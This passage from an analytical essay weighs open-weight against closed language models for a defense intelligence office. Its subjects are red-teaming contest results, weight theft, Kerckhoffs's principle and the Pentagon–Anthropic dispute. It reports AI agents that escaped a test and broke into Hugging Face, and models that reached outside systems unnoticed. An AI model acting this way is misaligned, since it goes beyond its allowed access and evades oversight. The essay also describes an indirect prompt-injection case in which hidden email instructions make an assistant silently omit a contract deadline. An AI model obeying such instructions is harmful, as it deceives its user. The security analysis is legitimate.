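The adversary could instead prepare its article on an unrelated open model, but such attacks often fail. Hidden instructions that Hofer and colleagues prepared on a small Qwen model almost never worked on closed models. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes jailbreaks as similarly unreliable when transferred between models. An adversary attacking a Llama derivative can download the base model, which is a much better stand-in.

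A provider can fix a flaw for every customer at once, but that helps less on a classified network, where someone still has to bring the update inside.

### Closed models in public attack contests

The security company Gray Swan has run two large public red-teaming contests with AI companies and government institutes. Contestants played the part of attackers and had no access to the closed models' weights.

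*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first contest, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. They succeeded more than 62,000 times and got every model to commit every type of misbehavior tested. Instructions hidden in outside material worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

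The organizers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks. For most models, ten tries were enough to cause nearly every type of misbehavior. The attacks also worked on two closed models that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Attacks that had succeeded against the more resistant models were the most likely to work on other models. A closed model is therefore better protected against attacks developed on a weak open model than against attacks that have already worked on a strong closed one.

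The second contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, involved 464 people, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. It was stricter, because in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the model took a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. One scenario closely resembles the missing warship. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing message contains hidden instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets an ordinary-looking summary that doesn't mention the deadline.

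Attacks succeeded at least some of the time against all 13 models. The attack success rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%), both closed models. The organizers also replayed up to 2,679 successful attacks on each model, with these results for some of the models.

| Model | Weights | Replayed attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |
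| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |

The open-weight models were generally weaker, more likely because of how the companies trained them than because their weights were public. Contestants saw each model under a random name, so someone attacking Qwen could hardly have used its published files. Because the names were hidden, the contest also can't show how much worse the open models would have done against an attacker who studied their weights.

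A provider can give all its customers an improvement like Google's from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the gap between the two models may come from the test itself, because the replayed attacks included some that contestants had aimed at the older model but none aimed at the newer one.

At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, or about one success in 200 attempts, an adversary with a single attempt would almost certainly fail. One that could practice 1,000 times on the public version might expect about five working texts, if its attempts were as good as the contestants'. But the average is a poor guide to any particular task, because contestants never beat this model in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Contestants could also read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a foreign government would lack.

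None of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. An adversary preparing to attack an open-weight derivative might therefore benefit from practicing on a strong closed model too, if it could do so without the provider noticing.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the second study, so its ranking of models should be treated with some care, but their involvement is little reason to doubt that all 13 were vulnerable.

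### A theft that nobody notices

A closed model's weights stay secret only as long as the provider can protect them. A thief copies the files, so nothing goes missing. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in about four and a half hours.

A state that stole the weights would have good reason to hide the theft, so the intelligence office would learn of it only if the provider noticed it and told the office.

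The absence of a reported theft of model weights doesn't prove that none has happened, because victims can miss intrusions. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, recounts that the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July turned out to be OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a test. Anthropic then reviewed its records and found three cases in which its models had reached outside systems during tests. In two of them, the affected organizations had not noticed. Ondrejka reports no theft of model weights in these incidents.

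Anyone who stole the weights would have white-box access to the exact model the office uses, and the theft would also expose every other customer using the same weights. If the chance of an unnoticed theft were 3% a year (an invented figure), it would reach about 14% over five years, which is long enough for the office to build procedures that wrongly assume the weights are still secret.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

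Cryptographers have had a rule for this problem since 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. Under what is now called Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army that loses a cipher machine or manual can then keep its messages secure by changing the key, which it can do overnight.

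In a modern cipher, the sender computes

c = E(k, m)

where m is the message, k is the key and c is the scrambled text. Everyone can know the method, E. If k consists of 128 random bits, there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If guessing is the only way in, a computer that tries a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. If the key leaks, the sender picks another, and the cipher is as strong as before.

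This is a weak argument for publishing a language model's weights, because the model has nothing that corresponds to k. Its weights, θ, and its input fix the probability of every possible answer. A deployer also can't quickly replace θ when somebody finds a weakness. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, and many attacks on the base model still work on the fine-tuned one. A different base model might have different weaknesses, but the contractor would have to repeat the tuning and testing.

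Publishing a good cipher also gives away little, because cryptographers have attacked the method in public for years without breaking it. A model's weaknesses lie in its weights, so anyone who publishes the weights publishes the weaknesses too, although an attacker still has to find them.

Tan and colleagues rewrite a public model in a secret way before fine-tuning it, and this secret is the closest thing to a key. A deployer can choose a new one but must then fine-tune the model again, and some jailbreaks still work.

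Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't favor closed models either. A provider that relied only on the secrecy of its weights would be using them as a key, and they are very poorly suited to that. A good key is short, easy to replace and different for each user. The weights of a large closed model take up terabytes, replacing them requires another expensive round of training, and many customers share the same ones.

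The principle does apply to the ordinary software around a model, open or closed, because that software's limits on what the model can do still hold when an adversary has read the code. The remaining secrets are passwords and signing keys, which the office can change.

### Does public inspection make models safer?

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, goes further and argues that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source", according to TechSpot. He has a large commercial interest in the claim. NVIDIA sells the chips that users of open models need, has a Pentagon agreement centered on its own Nemotron models, and backs Reflection, another developer with a Pentagon agreement.

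The argument that openness improves security is familiar from ordinary software, where more readers find more bugs and someone repairs them. In its 2024 analysis, CSIS suggests more mildly that open weights might make vulnerabilities easier to detect.

The history of SecAlign offers some support for Huang's argument, since outside researchers used the weights of defended models to expose its weakness and others then developed a better method. But a programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines, while fixing a model usually means training it again. Meanwhile, attackers can read the same research and use it against everyone who still runs the old model. Huang is probably right that openness helps people discover flaws sooner, but it is less clear that this makes deployed systems safer.

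### Why defense users choose open models

The most obvious reason defense users choose open models is isolation. Ondrejka, whose company Onebrief sells planning software to military commands, argues that users in classified and disconnected environments need models they can run on their own hardware because they can't call a commercial service.

This is true of a laptop on a ship without a connection, but not of every classified network. A provider can agree to put a closed model inside a secure cloud. Anthropic's Claude was already running on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit, according to Breaking Defense. But the office can install an open model on any machine powerful enough to run it, without asking the developer.

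CSIS puts more emphasis on maintenance. It compares model weights to the technical data that mechanics need to service an aircraft. In its nearly $70 billion program for a new assault aircraft, the Army chose a supplier that provided full access to this data over one that bid $3.6 billion less. Someone similarly has to retune a military model as conditions change. A closed provider is unlikely to give its weights to a rival contractor, whereas any qualified firm can work on Llama. CSIS adds that having open alternatives would give the government more leverage in negotiations with closed providers.

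An office can lose this advantage if its contract lets the contractor own the fine-tuned weights and the training data. A replacement contractor would have to start again from the public base model, so the office would depend on its current contractor instead of on a model provider.

Inspecting a model is useful even though nobody can read its behavior directly from its weights. The office can run a million test articles on its own copy without revealing to a provider which ships it cares about. If the summarizer starts leaving things out, engineers can examine its internal calculations. CSIS notes that the performance of closed models has drifted over time, and a customer without the weights has trouble finding out why.

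Open weights also let defense users change what a model refuses to do. Scale AI could train Defense Llama to answer questions about weapons without involving another company's engineers, whereas the customer of a closed model has to negotiate with its developer. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation, so its status remains disputed. The Pentagon evidently wanted fewer refusals but could not make that change without OpenAI.

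Refusals can also hinder defensive work. After closed models blocked requests from Hugging Face's investigators, a Chinese open model helped them work through more than 17,000 logged events in hours. Ondrejka says this would usually take days.

CSIS called its own evidence preliminary and asked the Pentagon to collect data on where it uses open models and what they save. Its reasons are sensible, but most rest on analogies with aircraft and ordinary software.

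### Anthropic and the fear of a provider's control

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave another reason when the Pentagon cleared eight firms for its classified networks in May 2026. He told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that the department had signed up both open-source and proprietary suppliers for "diversity of supply". According to Breaking Defense, the remark was aimed at Anthropic.

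The dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February that the company accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused to give up its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

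The two sides also disagreed about what Anthropic could do to a model the military was already using. Michael cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government's lawyer worried about restrictions built into the software "that the government isn't aware of".

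In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), the majority noted that restrictions Anthropic encodes into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". Bot Mutiny reports that the court replied that the company shapes each new version in training, and that the department can't rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

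CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary from a technology trade association, explains that the majority considered Anthropic's motives irrelevant, so the ruling does not mean that the company sabotaged anything. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for saboteurs who act by deception, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

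The law is also unsettled. In August, a federal court in California threw out a parallel designation, made under a different statute, as unconstitutional retaliation. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the Washington case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

A civilian example shows the control a provider has over a closed model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, then reversed the policy in June after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Customers of the online service had little say, though the military's copy of Claude may have been much better protected against sudden changes.

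Meta can't change or withdraw a copy of Llama that an office has downloaded, even if it objects to the office's work. But the court's point about new versions applies to open models as well. Meta decides how to train its next model, what license to attach and whether to publish the weights, and it has already kept its most capable models closed. The office can still keep the old weights and pay somebody to improve them, or switch to another developer without losing what it has.

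Having several suppliers helps only if they have usable models. According to TechSpot, Reflection had not yet released a model when the Pentagon announced its agreement with the company.

### OpenAI's agreement as the closed alternative

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on February 27, 2026, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, describes the control the company kept. The department may use the system for all lawful purposes, subject to stated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI provides it only through the cloud. The company runs and updates the safety filters, has engineers and researchers with security clearances work alongside government users, and can end the contract if the department breaks its terms.

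For the intelligence office, this arrangement has clear security benefits. The weights don't sit on dozens of laptops that someone could lose. Specialists who see many attacks maintain the filters, and cleared staff could look into a strange digest. An office running an open model has to do this work itself or hire a contractor.

Under the same arrangement, outsiders watch the office's work. OpenAI describes its filters mainly as a way to verify that the government respects the agreed limits, and doesn't mention catching foreign attacks in that description. It also won't install its models on edge devices, which are machines in the field that work without the cloud. Under language added in March, defense intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a separate agreement, so the office might not be eligible.

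OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems. That gives it technical power over its model comparable to what worried the Pentagon in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI, so its objection to Anthropic seems to have been more about whether it trusted Anthropic to agree to its requests than about how closed models work.

### What an open model costs

An office that insists on American open weights usually gives up some capability. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. In May 2026, government testers put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. The gap for American open models may have been wider, since Ondrejka wrote in August that the best freely downloadable models increasingly came from China. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open in October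 has probably narrowed that gap, but Meta already had a newer version by then.

A lag of some months matters little for a one-page digest, but it matters more for defending a network against attackers who use the best model they can get. The office also shouldn't assume that a more capable model is harder to fool. In the second red-teaming contest, the correlation between capability and resistance to attack was weak and could have been due to chance.

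Nobody monitors an open model on behalf of all its users. If the same trick fools AI summarizers in five ministries, each ministry sees one odd summary, whereas a provider serving all five might see a pattern. The developer also cannot recall a flawed release.

An office with a secure cloud and a trusted provider would probably be safer from planted articles with one of the most resistant closed models. But a unit that must keep working without a connection, or during a dispute with its supplier, has a strong reason to accept the extra risk of an open model.

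| Threat | Open-weight model | Closed model | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private practice on the model | Easy on the base model | Needs an account the provider can watch, or stolen weights | Closed |
| Instructions hidden in documents | Generally weaker in the 2026 contest | Ranges from very resistant to no better than open models | The best closed models |
| Theft of weights | Only the private derivative is left to steal | One unnoticed theft exposes every customer | Neither |
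| Flaw found after release | Each deployer has to update its own copy | The provider can update everyone | Closed |
| Backdoor from training | The deployer can search the weights | The deployer relies on the provider's checks | Open, slightly |
| Provider changes or withdraws the model | Can't affect a downloaded copy | Possible, within the contract | Open |
| Outsiders see the office's queries | Avoidable | The provider's staff may see them | Open |
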